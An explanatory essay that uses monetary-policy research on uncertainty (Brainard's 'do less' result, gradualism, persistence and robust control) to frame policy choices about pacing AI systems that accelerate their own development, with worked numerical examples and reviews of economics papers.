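# Gradual or preemptive action under uncertainty: lessons from monetary policy for self-accelerating AI

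## Two rules for acting under uncertainty, and why AI raises the question

AI systems now do a growing share of the research used to build new AI systems, and there are signs that this is speeding up AI progress. The acceleration may fade, or it may run ahead of what people can understand and control. Governments and AI companies could restrict development, but they do not know how much a given restriction would improve safety, and some restrictions could do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early can lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

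Central banks have long faced a choice of this kind. They change interest rates without knowing exactly how strongly or how soon the change will work, and economists who study them have arrived at two rules:

- When the effect of a measure is uncertain, use less of it than the best estimate of its effect would call for.
- When delay could let a problem grow past the point where the available tools can deal with it, act before the problem appears, and by more than current conditions seem to require.

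The first rule goes back to a 1967 paper by the economist William Brainard. In 1995 Alan Blinder, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), turned it into practical advice, saying that policymakers should work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty, "and then do less". Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust, as *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) records. The advice can change with the assumptions about what is uncertain.

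Each rule can be right under its own conditions, but it is hard to tell which conditions hold for AI. No published work appears to make the full comparison with central banking, so most of the links between the two fields are inference.

### What a central bank does

A central bank tries to keep inflation, the rate at which prices in general rise, close to a target. The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England all aim for 2% a year. Their main tool is the policy rate, the short-term interest rate they set. When the policy rate goes up, commercial banks charge more for loans, households and firms borrow and spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. A cut has the opposite effects.

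Central banks are very confident that this long chain works, according to the Banque de France, the French central bank, but they are unsure of the timing and size of the effect. A common rule of thumb is that a change in the policy rate takes one to two years to have its full effect on inflation. A central bank therefore sets today's rate with next year's prices in mind, and by the time the effect appears, other shocks have made it harder to tell whether the bank did too much or too little. Part of this problem is what economists call multiplier uncertainty, which means not knowing how much effect one unit of policy has. For example, raising the rate by one percentage point might lower inflation by half a point, or by one and a half.

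To compare policies, economists assign a penalty to each miss of the target, usually the square of the miss. Inflation one point away from target has a penalty of 1, two points away 4, and three points away 9, whether inflation is too high or too low. A guaranteed miss of half a point has a penalty of 0.25, while a coin toss between hitting the target exactly and missing it by a full point has an average penalty of 0.5, although the average miss is the same. A policymaker with this penalty will therefore accept being slightly off target most of the time to avoid occasionally being far off. The penalty also rises smoothly, with no level of inflation at which the damage becomes permanent.

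The policy rate has a lower bound, a level near zero below which a central bank cannot usefully cut it. If banks charged savers much for holding deposits, savers would withdraw their money as cash, which pays no interest but keeps its face value. The exact bound varies, and a few central banks have set slightly negative rates. A central bank with a policy rate of 5% can respond to a recession with several large cuts, but at 0.5% it has almost no room to cut. Rates near the lower bound are an example of a nonlinear danger, meaning a region where harm rises sharply or the usual tools stop working.

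### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, but writers differ on how much of that research AI must do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from cases where humans still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, and includes gains that quickly fizzle out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that by this standard "we are not there yet". The wide sense suits a question about policy better, because policy decisions come up long before AI does all of the work.

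The best public evidence that the process has begun to matter comes from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, going through internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had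 several plausible readings. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Faster progress doesn't prove there is a feedback loop, though, because people can also speed up progress by finding better methods without AI's help. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best score on an index of model capabilities starts climbing 90% faster in April 2024, when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI loosely links the change to more training by trial and reward and to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

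The doubling may also understate how much AI now speeds up researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubling in overall progress to estimate the speedup in researchers' labour. Labour has to speed up by much more than progress does, because progress also comes from adding compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and because developing better algorithms takes compute for testing ideas as well as labour. On Cotra's rough assumptions, doubling progress required labour to speed up four to nine times at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times by now, since the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

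Two opposing effects determine what happens next. Each improvement in AI software enlarges the automated workforce, because the same chips can then run more or better AI researchers. But each improvement also takes more work than the last. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first doubling of AI efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the research workforce.

- If every doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Progress slows and in practice levels off.
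- If every doubling takes twice as much work, each one takes 12 months. Progress continues steadily.
- If every doubling takes one and a half times as much work, the second takes 9 months, the third under 7 and the fourth about 5. Progress accelerates.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort. Progress fades over time if the number is below 1, keeps its pace at 1, and accelerates for as long as the number stays above 1. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all of the research, the number stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared.

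Those conditions are very uncertain, and the estimates rest on limited data. Experiments need compute, and Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether a compute shortage would stop the acceleration. Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time, and a large training run can take three months or more no matter how capable the researchers are. Anthropic has already run into a small version of this problem, because Claude now writes so much of its code that human review holds up the rest of the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a feedback loop does not by itself determine what pattern growth will follow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting the loop as self-sustaining only if AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers.

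Even in the accelerating case, the acceleration can't continue forever. In the third example above, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is impossible. Ord shows that such growth requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink towards zero, and expects something to stop the real process before then, bending the curve into an S. But the bend could come many orders of magnitude above today's capabilities.

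One family of responses, called pacing, deliberately limits how fast frontier AI capabilities (those of the most capable models at a given time) advance, without necessarily stopping them. The term comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted it that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

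The comparison with interest rates is imperfect because it can be unclear whether slowing AI development would increase or reduce safety. A central bank is unsure how much a rate rise will lower inflation, but seldom doubts that the rise will lower it. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, but warns that one that only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

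### Smaller, slower, earlier, larger

Discussions of caution tend to conflate several things. The Banque de France quotes two central bankers on the same principle. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, compared policy with uncertain effects to a medicine of unknown potency, which one starts at a somewhat smaller dose. Mario Draghi, as president of the European Central Bank, said that in a dark room "you move with tiny steps". Powell's image is mainly about how much to do, while Draghi's is about how fast to do it, since someone taking tiny steps can still cross the whole room.

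Four words keep these matters apart:

- An **attenuated** response is smaller than the one a policymaker would choose if the policy's effect were known.
- A **forceful** response is larger than that.
- A **gradual** response reaches its final setting in several small steps instead of one, whatever that setting is.
- A **preemptive** response comes before the problem shows up in the data, whatever its size.

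Doubt about a policy's effect can favour both a smaller move and a slower one, but economists need different models to show each. Brainard's model covers a single decision, so it can support a smaller move but not a slower one. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends it over time and finds that gradual adjustment is then the best policy. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* also describes research on whether this kind of uncertainty could justify a "slower, or smoother" response. A central bank may move gradually for other reasons too, such as limiting harm to output or protecting the financial system.

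An example with interest rates shows how all four differ. Inflation is at its 2% target, but energy prices have jumped and will probably push it up over the coming year. Economists at the central bank estimate that a rate rise of two percentage points would be right if it had exactly the average effect. Four central banks in this position might do the following.

| Central bank | First move | Total rise in the policy rate | Steps | In the terms above |
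|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Now, with inflation still at 2% | 0.5 points | One | Preemptive and attenuated |
| B | In a year, with inflation at 4% | 3 points | One | Late and forceful |
| C | In a year, with inflation at 4% | 2 points | Eight quarter-points | Late and gradual, but full size |
| D | Now, with inflation still at 2% | 3 points | One | Preemptive and forceful |

Bank A raises its rate early but only a little, while bank B waits and raises it a lot. Bank C probably looks the most cautious at any single meeting, but it ends up raising its rate four times as far as bank A. For simplicity, the table keeps the right response fixed at two points, which makes waiting look better than it should. If high inflation leads workers and firms to expect more of it, the problem has persistence, meaning that much of it carries over or grows into the next period. A bank that starts a year later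 may then need a larger rise to get the same result.

Banks A and D both take insurance actions, meaning they act before the danger appears and accept a known downside if it never does. If energy prices fall back next month, bank A will have slowed its economy slightly for no benefit, while bank D, whose rate rise was six times as large, may have caused a recession.

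## Brainard's result: when a policy's effect is uncertain, do less

Before Brainard, the standard advice to a policymaker facing uncertainty was to make the best possible forecast and then act as if it were certain. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 showed that this advice is exactly right under some conditions, a result economists call certainty equivalence.

Suppose a central bank expects to miss its target by a gap g if it does nothing. It applies an amount of policy P, and each unit of policy closes m units of the gap. A shock from outside, such as a bad harvest, then moves the outcome up or down by an amount that averages zero and has variance s². (Variance is the average squared distance from the average.) With a squared penalty,

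expected penalty = (g − mP)² + s²

Setting P = g/m makes the first term zero, and the second term doesn't depend on P. Say the gap is 10, each unit of policy closes 1 unit of it, and the shock adds or subtracts 3 with equal chance. The expected penalty is then 9 after a full response of 10, and 13 after a response of 8. Larger shocks raise both penalties by the same amount, so the full response is still best.

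For this to work, the central bank must know the current state of the economy, the form of the relationships within it, and the strength of each one, as the Bank of England explains. Brainard asked what happens when the bank is unsure how strongly its policy affects the economy, which is known as multiplier uncertainty.

### Deriving the formula

In Brainard (1967), *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, the effect of one unit of policy has mean m and variance v. The outside shock still adds its constant s², but this doesn't affect the choice, so the formulas below omit it.

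The expected value of a squared miss equals the square of the average miss plus the variance of the miss. The average miss is g − mP, as before. But if each unit of policy turns out weaker or stronger than expected, P units multiply that error by P, which gives the miss a variance of vP². So

expected penalty = (g − mP)² + vP²

At the lowest point of this curve its slope is zero, which means −2m(g − mP) + 2vP = 0. Solving for P gives

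P = mg / (m² + v)

If v is zero, this is the full response g/m. Any uncertainty about the effect makes it smaller.

If the gap is 10 and there is an even chance that each unit of response closes 0.5 or 1.5 units of it, the average effect is 1 and the variance is 0.25. The full response of 10 then closes either 5 or 15, so the bank misses by 5 either way and the penalty is 25. A response of 8 closes either 4 or 12. That leaves a miss of 6 or 2, with penalties of 36 and 4, which average 20. Under the formula, 8 is the best response, since 10 divided by 1.25 is 8.

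| Amount of policy | Average miss | Penalty from the average miss | Penalty from uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 12 | −2 | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The first units of policy reduce the total penalty, but the last ones increase it. Going from 0 to 1 cuts the penalty from the average miss by 19 and adds only 0.25 through uncertainty. Going from 9 to 10 cuts the penalty from the average miss by only 1 and adds 4.75 through uncertainty.

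A bank that follows the formula therefore stops while it still expects to fall short of its target. *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (Williams, 2013) used this point to answer critics who argued that the Federal Reserve must be doing too little because forecasts showed persistently low inflation and high unemployment. When the effect of policy is uncertain, even a well-chosen policy can produce such forecasts, so the forecasts alone could not show whether the critics were right.

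Williams also gives a formula for the size of the reduction. The t-statistic, t, is the average effect divided by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), and the best response is 1/(1 + 1/t²) of the full response. In the example, t is 2, so the share is 80%. If the variance rises from 0.25 to 1, t falls to 1 and the best response falls to 5, with an expected penalty of 50. The full response then has an expected penalty of 100, the same as doing nothing, and with any more uncertainty it is worse than doing nothing.

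The best response is never zero, however large the variance, unless the policy's average effect is zero. Williams likewise concludes that "uncertainty does not imply inaction". The share of the gap that policy should close doesn't depend on the gap's size, so a problem twice as large calls for twice the response.

### What the formula takes for granted

The result depends on five premises:

- The penalty is the squared miss, and misses in either direction count equally.
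- The policymaker knows the average effect of the tool and the variance around it.
- The tool has no limit, so the policymaker can always apply the amount the formula gives.
- Doing nothing adds no uncertainty of its own.
- There is only one decision, with no later chance to learn, correct a mistake or face a problem that has grown.

The result depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose, in the example, that closing too little of the gap is three times as bad as closing too much by the same amount. The best response is then exactly 10, the same as with no uncertainty, and it is above 10 if the ratio is greater than three to one. The policymaker dislikes uncertainty as much as before, but now does more to avoid closing too little of the gap.

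Knowing the variance is also difficult. A policymaker who thinks the variance is 0.25 when it is 1 will respond with 8 instead of 5, and the expected penalty will be 68 instead of 50. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews attempts to estimate two of the most important numbers in monetary policy, one of which is how strongly inflation responds to slack in the economy. After seventy years, the credible methods give a range for each number instead of a single figure.

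Brainard's formula pulls the response towards zero because it assumes that policy adds no uncertainty only when P is zero. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is contained in the term vP², which is zero when P is zero. But the model doesn't specify which real setting corresponds to P = 0. For a central bank, it could be the current policy rate or the neutral rate, which neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. If the current rate is far from neutral, these two readings of "do less" can imply opposite moves.

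### Correlated errors and several tools

Brainard saw that the result can fail if the size of the problem and the strength of the tool are related. Suppose the gap will turn out to be 15 if each unit of policy closes 1.5, and 5 if each unit closes 0.5. A full response of 10 now closes the gap exactly in both cases, and there is no reason to do less. If the tool is instead weak when the gap is large and strong when it is small, the best response falls to 6. With c for the covariance, a measure of how far the gap and the effect move together, the general formula is

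P = (mg + c) / (m² + v)

*Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* (Martin, 1999) describes a favourable case of this sort in a model of inflation. If interest rates work best when inflation is most stubborn, a forceful policy acts as insurance, because it has the most effect when it is most needed. Martin considers this an optimistic way to run an economy, and the evidence for it is thin. Studies of the United States and Britain found little sign that uncertainty about a policy's effects called for a stronger response, although one study of Australia found that it did.

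A second qualification applies when policymakers have more than one tool. If the effects were certain, one tool would be enough to hit one target. Brainard found that under uncertainty it is generally best to use all of them, for the same reason that investors hold more than one stock. Suppose two tools each have an average effect of 1 and a variance of 0.25, with unrelated errors. Splitting the response equally between them halves the variance of the combined effect. The best total response rises from 8 to about 8.9, and the expected penalty falls from 20 to about 11. Even a less reliable tool should be used for part of the response, as long as its errors are independent of the other tool's.

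Williams reaches a different conclusion about the tools the Federal Reserve was using in 2013. In that model, large bond purchases affect the economy through the same channel as the policy rate, so they carry all the risk of a rate cut plus some of their own, and combining the two does not spread the risk. The Fed should use only the policy rate until it reaches zero, and then buy bonds, but fewer than it would if their effect were known. Using several tools therefore reduces the risk only if they can fail for different reasons.

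### From a smaller move to a series of small steps

Blinder's "then do less" turns the formula into a rule of thumb that a committee can follow. The Federal Reserve (2024) describes Brainard's own method similarly, as finding the best policy for a world without uncertainty and then adjusting it. In the running example, the committee would calculate 10 and choose something like 8. Blinder's version leaves out the size of the reduction, which depends on how well the committee knows the effect of its tool.

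The bank in Brainard's model applies all 8 units at once, so none of this is a reason for the committee to move slowly. But Blinder also advised central bankers not to "oversteer the ship", which sounds more like a warning against sudden movements, and real central banks tend to move in small steps. Across two Federal Reserve series covering 1974–79 and 1984–97, 88% of changes in the target rate went in the same direction as the change before.

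One possible link is persistence. Martin examines a bank that at first closes only part of the gap, 80% on average in the running example, and has to deal with the rest later. If the remainder neither grows nor shrinks by itself, the bank responds to a gap of 10 units by applying 8 units, then 1.6, then 0.32, and so on. The total is 10, the same as under certainty, so uncertainty spreads the response over time without reducing it. If the gap would halve by itself each period, the total is about 11% smaller than under certainty, because some of the problem goes away while the bank waits. If the gap would grow by half each period, the total is about 14% larger. These figures assume that the bank knows how persistent the gap is. When it doesn't, the best response can be stronger than under certainty.

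Martin's model makes policy last longer, but the first move is still by far the largest, so it doesn't produce the series of similar-sized steps that central banks take. Sack (1998), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and Gradual Monetary Policy*, gets closer to that pattern by changing where uncertainty is lowest.

In Sack's model, the Federal Reserve has just seen how much the economy produces at the current policy rate, but it doesn't know how much output would change if the rate changed. On a graph of output against the rate, a strong effect is a steep line and a weak effect is a shallow one. Both lines must pass through the point the Fed has just observed, and they move apart as the rate moves away from it, so uncertainty about output grows with the distance from the current rate. If the Fed moves the rate part of the way and observes output again, it has a new point that both lines must pass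 through. A further move in the same direction is then less risky than it was before, so the Fed takes another step.

Sack illustrates this with a simulated shock that would call for an immediate cut of 1.14 percentage points if the Fed ignored its uncertainty. With uncertainty included, the best policy is four cuts of about 0.28 points each. The Fed learns as it cuts, and its uncertainty, measured by the variance of the policy effect, falls from 10.26 to 1.18. When a shock in the opposite direction arrives, the Fed responds as aggressively as a bank that ignored uncertainty. Then the rate stops moving, and the Fed's knowledge slowly goes out of date because the true effect drifts over time. Inaction therefore has a drawback in this model that it doesn't have in Brainard's, since a policymaker who leaves a tool alone for long enough no longer knows what it does.

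If a policymaker learns by moving, though, a deliberately large move could speed up the learning. Sack finds that small steps can still be best when uncertainty is high, learning is difficult and the policymaker puts much more weight on the present than on the future. Wieland, in *Monetary policy and uncertainty about the natural unemployment rate*, weighs caution against experiment in a different model and finds that the best policy is usually still less aggressive than one that ignores uncertainty. The exceptions come when uncertainty is very high and inflation is close to target, which is when an experiment is most informative and a large response is least needed.

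Small steps have this advantage only if the results arrive before the next decision. In the model, the Fed sees the full result of each move before making another, but real rate changes take a year or two to have their full effect. Sack acknowledges this simplification and notes that financial markets react much sooner. Still, a central bank that changes its rate every six weeks usually takes the next step before it knows how the last one affected inflation.

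The historical pattern doesn't prove that learning is the reason for small steps, either. Sack finds that the Fed responded faster after periods when it had changed its rate a lot, as the model predicts, but calls this evidence only suggestive. *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy* presents both the explanation from Brainard and Sack and a rival one by the economist Michael Woodford, in which a central bank gains from committing to gradual moves.

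### How much less?

The formula can justify a tiny reduction or a huge one, depending on how well the policymaker knows the policy's effect. *Rethinking the Role of NAIRU in Monetary Policy* (Estrella and Mishkin, 1999) provides a well-known estimate for the United States. It used annual data from 1956 to 1996 to estimate how strongly interest rates affect unemployment. The t-statistic was 6.3, which implies that the Fed should reduce its response by only 2.5%. A planned rate rise of two percentage points would become 1.95 points, a difference too small to matter because the Fed moves rates in quarter-points.

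This calculation assumes the form of the model is known. Estrella and Mishkin warn that economists may choose the wrong model, and that the uncertainty this adds may be harder to measure.

Sack (1998), in *Does the Fed Act Gradually?*, found a much larger effect in a statistical model with many more coefficients, estimated on monthly data from 1983 to 1996. When uncertainty about those coefficients was ignored, the best policy moved the rate much more sharply than the Fed did, and the Fed took about six months to catch up with it. Including the uncertainty cut the delay to about three months and made the best policy only slightly more volatile than the Fed's actual policy.

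This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the model's estimates of policy's effects are most certain when the Fed behaves as it has in the past. The Fed had moved gradually, so the calculation favoured moving gradually again. This can help explain why a cautious central bank stays cautious, but not why it became cautious.

Rudebusch (2001), in *Is The Fed Too Timid?*, also tried to explain why the Fed's responses were milder than economic models imply they should be. The San Francisco Fed's *Uncertainty and Monetary Policy* reports that uncertainty about the coefficients made almost no difference in that study, and that unreliable data mattered more. The Bank of England explains how unreliable data can justify a smaller response. If early figures show output and inflation rising, the cause may be strong demand, which calls for a rate rise. It may also be a supply problem, which can call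 for a cut, or a mistake in the figures. A response that allows for all three will be milder than one that assumes strong demand.

Much of the disagreement may come from the models. *Should central banks be more aggressive?*, a working paper from Sweden's central bank, compares a model whose relationships the economist restricts in advance with an unrestricted version of the same model. The unrestricted version implies less volatile policy, and accounting for uncertainty about the policy's effects brings that policy very close to what the Fed did. A plausible reason is that a restricted model has fewer numbers to estimate, so each estimate is more precise and uncertainty seems to justify only a small reduction in the policy response. If the restrictions are wrong, the estimates are less precise than they appear.

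The 2.5% figure relied on four decades of data about a tool the Fed used throughout. The right reduction could be far larger for a policy that nobody has tried, because no such data exist for it.

### When policymakers have to estimate the effect

In Brainard's formula, the average and variance of a policy's effect are known. In practice, economists estimate the effect from limited data, then often treat the estimate as exact and divide the gap by it. Two papers from October 2026 find that this "plug-in" rule performs badly.

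The trouble comes from estimates that are too low. Suppose the gap is 10 and the true effect is 1. An estimate of 1.5 leads to a response of 6.7 and a penalty of about 11. An estimate of 0.5 is off by the same amount but leads to a response of 20 and a penalty of 100, as bad as doing nothing. An estimate of 0.1 leads to a response of 100 and a penalty of 8,100. Such low estimates may be rare, but *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) shows that the expected penalty can still be infinite, because the penalty grows so fast as the estimate approaches zero.

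Brainard's formula solves this problem. If the estimate is 0.1 and its standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) is 0.5, the formula gives a response of about 3.8 instead of 100. With that standard error, the response can't exceed 10, whatever the estimate.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, tested the two approaches on simulated data resembling American monetary policy. A rule that allowed for uncertainty had a lower expected penalty than the plug-in rule in 95.1% to 99.9% of the many possible sets of true effects they drew. They also measured regret, the extra penalty compared with a policymaker who knows the true effects. The plug-in rule's typical regret was almost eight times that of the rule that allowed for uncertainty when each policy move surprised the public, and three times when the central bank announced its path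 in advance.

They then asked what each rule would have recommended to the Fed at the start of 2006, using only the data available by the end of 2005. If policy worked through surprises, both rules recommended much tighter policy than the Fed chose, though the cautious rule, which allowed for uncertainty, gave a smoother and more moderate path. If policy was announced, the cautious rule recommended raising rates moderately and later lowering them. The plug-in rule's recommendation changed in both shape and direction between the surprise and announced cases. "Do less" therefore means doing less than the same model would recommend under certainty, which can still be more than policymakers are doing now.

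Montiel Olea and colleagues also look for the minimax rule, which has the smallest expected penalty under the worst possible true effects. When there is more than one target, that rule is to do nothing, regardless of the data, because the policy might push the targets in such unhelpful directions that any attempt to use it only adds noise. This covers most real decisions, since inflation next year and inflation the year after count as two targets.

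They still advise against doing nothing, because that ignores everything policymakers could learn from the data. They recommend a version of Brainard's rule instead. With one policy tool, its worst-case expected penalty is at most 10.4% higher than that of doing nothing. Its possible gains are much larger, because the rule approaches the ideal response as the estimates become more precise. The rule can correct for noise in the estimates but not for bias, so they advise policymakers to choose an unbiased estimate, even if it is noisy, over a precise one that may be biased.

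Doing nothing has the best worst case in this model partly because the policymaker already has a forecast of what will happen without any action. Errors in that forecast add the same amount to the expected penalty of every choice, provided they are unrelated to errors in the estimated effects. For AI systems that may be speeding up their own development, the forecast of what happens without action is among the most uncertain inputs, and the worst case of doing nothing has no known limit.

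## Kinds of uncertainty that call for stronger action

In Brainard's model, the policymaker knows the problem but is unsure what effect the tool will have, and any gap that remains does no further harm. A central bank facing high inflation can't rely on these assumptions, because it may not know how much of that inflation will persist into next year. It may also distrust its estimates too much to assign probabilities to them, and the firms that set prices may have learned how it tends to react. Each of these complications can weaken or reverse the case for doing less, even when the policy rate is far above its lower bound.

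### When the problem may persist or grow

Suppose the gap is again 10 and each unit of policy, P, closes exactly one unit of it. This time the policy has a side effect, such as higher unemployment, with a penalty of 4P². The bank acts only once. Whatever it leaves open, 10 − P, counts now and again next period, when it is multiplied by an uncertain factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of w. The average of the squared factor is 1 + w, so

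expected penalty = 4P² + (2 + w)(10 − P)²

and the best response is P = 10(2 + w) / (6 + w).

If the bank knows that the remainder will stay the same size, w is zero and the best response is 3.3. If the remainder is equally likely to vanish or to double, w is 1 and the best response rises to 4.3. The average remainder is the same in both cases, but because the penalty is the square of the remainder, doubling adds more to the penalty than vanishing removes. A remainder of 6 becomes either 0 or 12, with penalties of 0 and 144. These average 72, twice the penalty of a remainder that stays at 6. The bank can't make the factor more predictable, so it responds more strongly to leave a smaller remainder for the factor to multiply.

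*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) argues that when the persistence of inflation is uncertain, a more aggressive policy response can be best because it reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakens the best response.

A real central bank faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose each unit of policy is also equally likely to close none of the gap or two units of it, regardless of how persistent the gap is. The effect per unit then has a variance of 1, which adds P² to the average squared remainder in both periods, and the best response becomes 10(2 + w) / (8 + 2w).

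| Variance of the persistence factor (w) | Best response, effect of policy known | Best response, effect of policy uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 4.9 |

Both columns rise, but the right-hand one never passes 5. Brainard's formula gives the same answer, 10/(1 + 1), for this gap and variance when policy has no side effects. The ceiling exists because the growth factor multiplies the whole remaining miss, including the part the unreliable tool creates. As the factor grows, the side effects of policy become negligible by comparison, but the tool's unreliability matters as much as before. The ceiling is the same if the bank is sure that growth will be fast, because the calculation uses only the average squared factor. In this example, growth strengthens the response without cancelling attenuation. A bank that can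 act repeatedly may do more in total, as in Martin's case of a growing gap, but its first move is still attenuated.

The table also shows that the two kinds of uncertainty balance when w is 2. The bank that is unsure of everything then responds with 3.3, the same as a bank that is sure of everything, and it responds more strongly when w is larger. *Cautious Monetary Policy* (Ferrara, 2025) summarises a condition of this kind that the economist Roger Craine found in 1979: the best response may be more aggressive if uncertainty about how the economy evolves outweighs uncertainty about the strength of policy. But if the variance of the policy's effect is 2 or more in the example, no amount of uncertainty about persistence will raise the response above 3.3.

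All of this assumes that the remainder grows by the same factor whatever its size, and that the tool works equally well on large and small problems. The ceiling may not hold if a problem can become too large for the tool to handle.

The argument also requires a penalty for using the policy tool. Without the term 4P², a bank that knew its tool's effect would close the whole gap at once, and persistence would be irrelevant. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) reports that in Söderström's model, too, uncertain persistence doesn't change policy if the central bank cares only about inflation. Yet the bank in Craine's model, which targets only output, still chooses a tighter policy when persistence is uncertain.

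Pinkwart traces the disagreement to an easily overlooked assumption about what the uncertain factor multiplies. In Söderström's model, it multiplies only the distance between inflation and its target, so it has no effect when inflation is on target. If it multiplies the whole inflation rate, higher inflation is always harder to predict, and the central bank keeps its policy rate somewhat higher as a standing precaution.

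Precaution can also push inflation away from the policymaker's target. Pinkwart considers a 2010 proposal by Olivier Blanchard and colleagues to raise the inflation target from 2% to 4%. If uncertainty is lowest at the old average of 2%, uncertain persistence supports a higher policy rate after the change, which pulls inflation back towards 2%. After a cut in the target, it would support a lower rate. So "stronger action" here means a stronger push towards the point where uncertainty is lowest, which is not necessarily the target.

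How much more strongly policy should respond depends mainly on whether inflation could plausibly be very persistent. *The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Tetlow, 2018) uses a small model of the economy in which persistence could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1, with an average of 0.88. At 1, a temporary shock raises inflation permanently unless policy responds.

The two ends of this range don't cancel out, because underestimating persistence is much worse than overestimating it by the same amount. As a simplified example, suppose inflation is one point off target, the bank does nothing, and the miss is multiplied by the same factor each period. The squared misses add up to 2.4 if the factor is 0.76 and 4.4 if it is 0.88, but their total grows without limit if it is 1. Tetlow finds that the bank should act as if persistence were about 0.94, well above its best estimate,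 and concludes that caution sometimes calls for a more aggressive response.

Tetlow uses a toy model, and the result depends on giving significant weight to persistence values near 1. The model also varies only one source of uncertainty at a time. When persistence, the natural unemployment rate and the effect of unemployment on inflation are all uncertain together, as in Wieland's model, the best policy is usually still cautious. Tetlow also notes that for many other parameters, the best response to uncertainty is a weaker policy or no change.

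### Planning for the worst plausible case

Tetlow's bank can assign a probability to each value of persistence. A bank that can't defend any such probabilities can instead choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists call this approach robust control.

Suppose the bank in the first version of the persistence example knows only that the factor lies between 0 and 2. The worst case is 2, whatever the bank does, and the best response to it is 5.6. The best response is 4.3 when the bank gives the two extremes equal chances, and 3.3 when it is sure the factor is 1. Similarly, Tetlow's bank would plan for a persistence of 1 instead of 0.94.

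Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, applies the method to a model based on American data. The bank is uncertain how strongly spending responds to interest rates and how strongly inflation responds to output. Each value may lie up to two standard errors from its estimate. Giannoni solves the problem as a game in which the bank chooses a rule for setting interest rates and an imaginary opponent then picks the most damaging values. The best rule generally responds more strongly to inflation and output than it would if both values were known, because a mild response would let inflation and output swing widely in the cases where outside shocks hit the economy hardest. Giannoni assumes that the bank commits to its rule at the start and keeps it even if it learns more about the economy.

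In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, Onatski and Stock (2002) also find that worst-case planning gives more aggressive policies "in most (but not all) cases".

*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), examines the euro area in early 2023, after inflation had passed 10%. IMF staff then expected the European Central Bank's policy rate to peak at 3.7%. Insuring against high inflation persistence would have required a peak up to 0.6 percentage points higher. If persistence had turned out to be low, the extra tightening would have made output more volatile, though they estimate that this effect would generally have been modest.

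Brandao-Marques and colleagues also simulate a central bank that assumes inflation has low persistence, waits for evidence and then corrects itself. It has to raise rates much further and faster than a bank that tightened more at the start as insurance, and the sudden tightening can disrupt financial markets. Sack's case for learning through small steps is therefore weaker if inflation becomes entrenched while the bank is learning.

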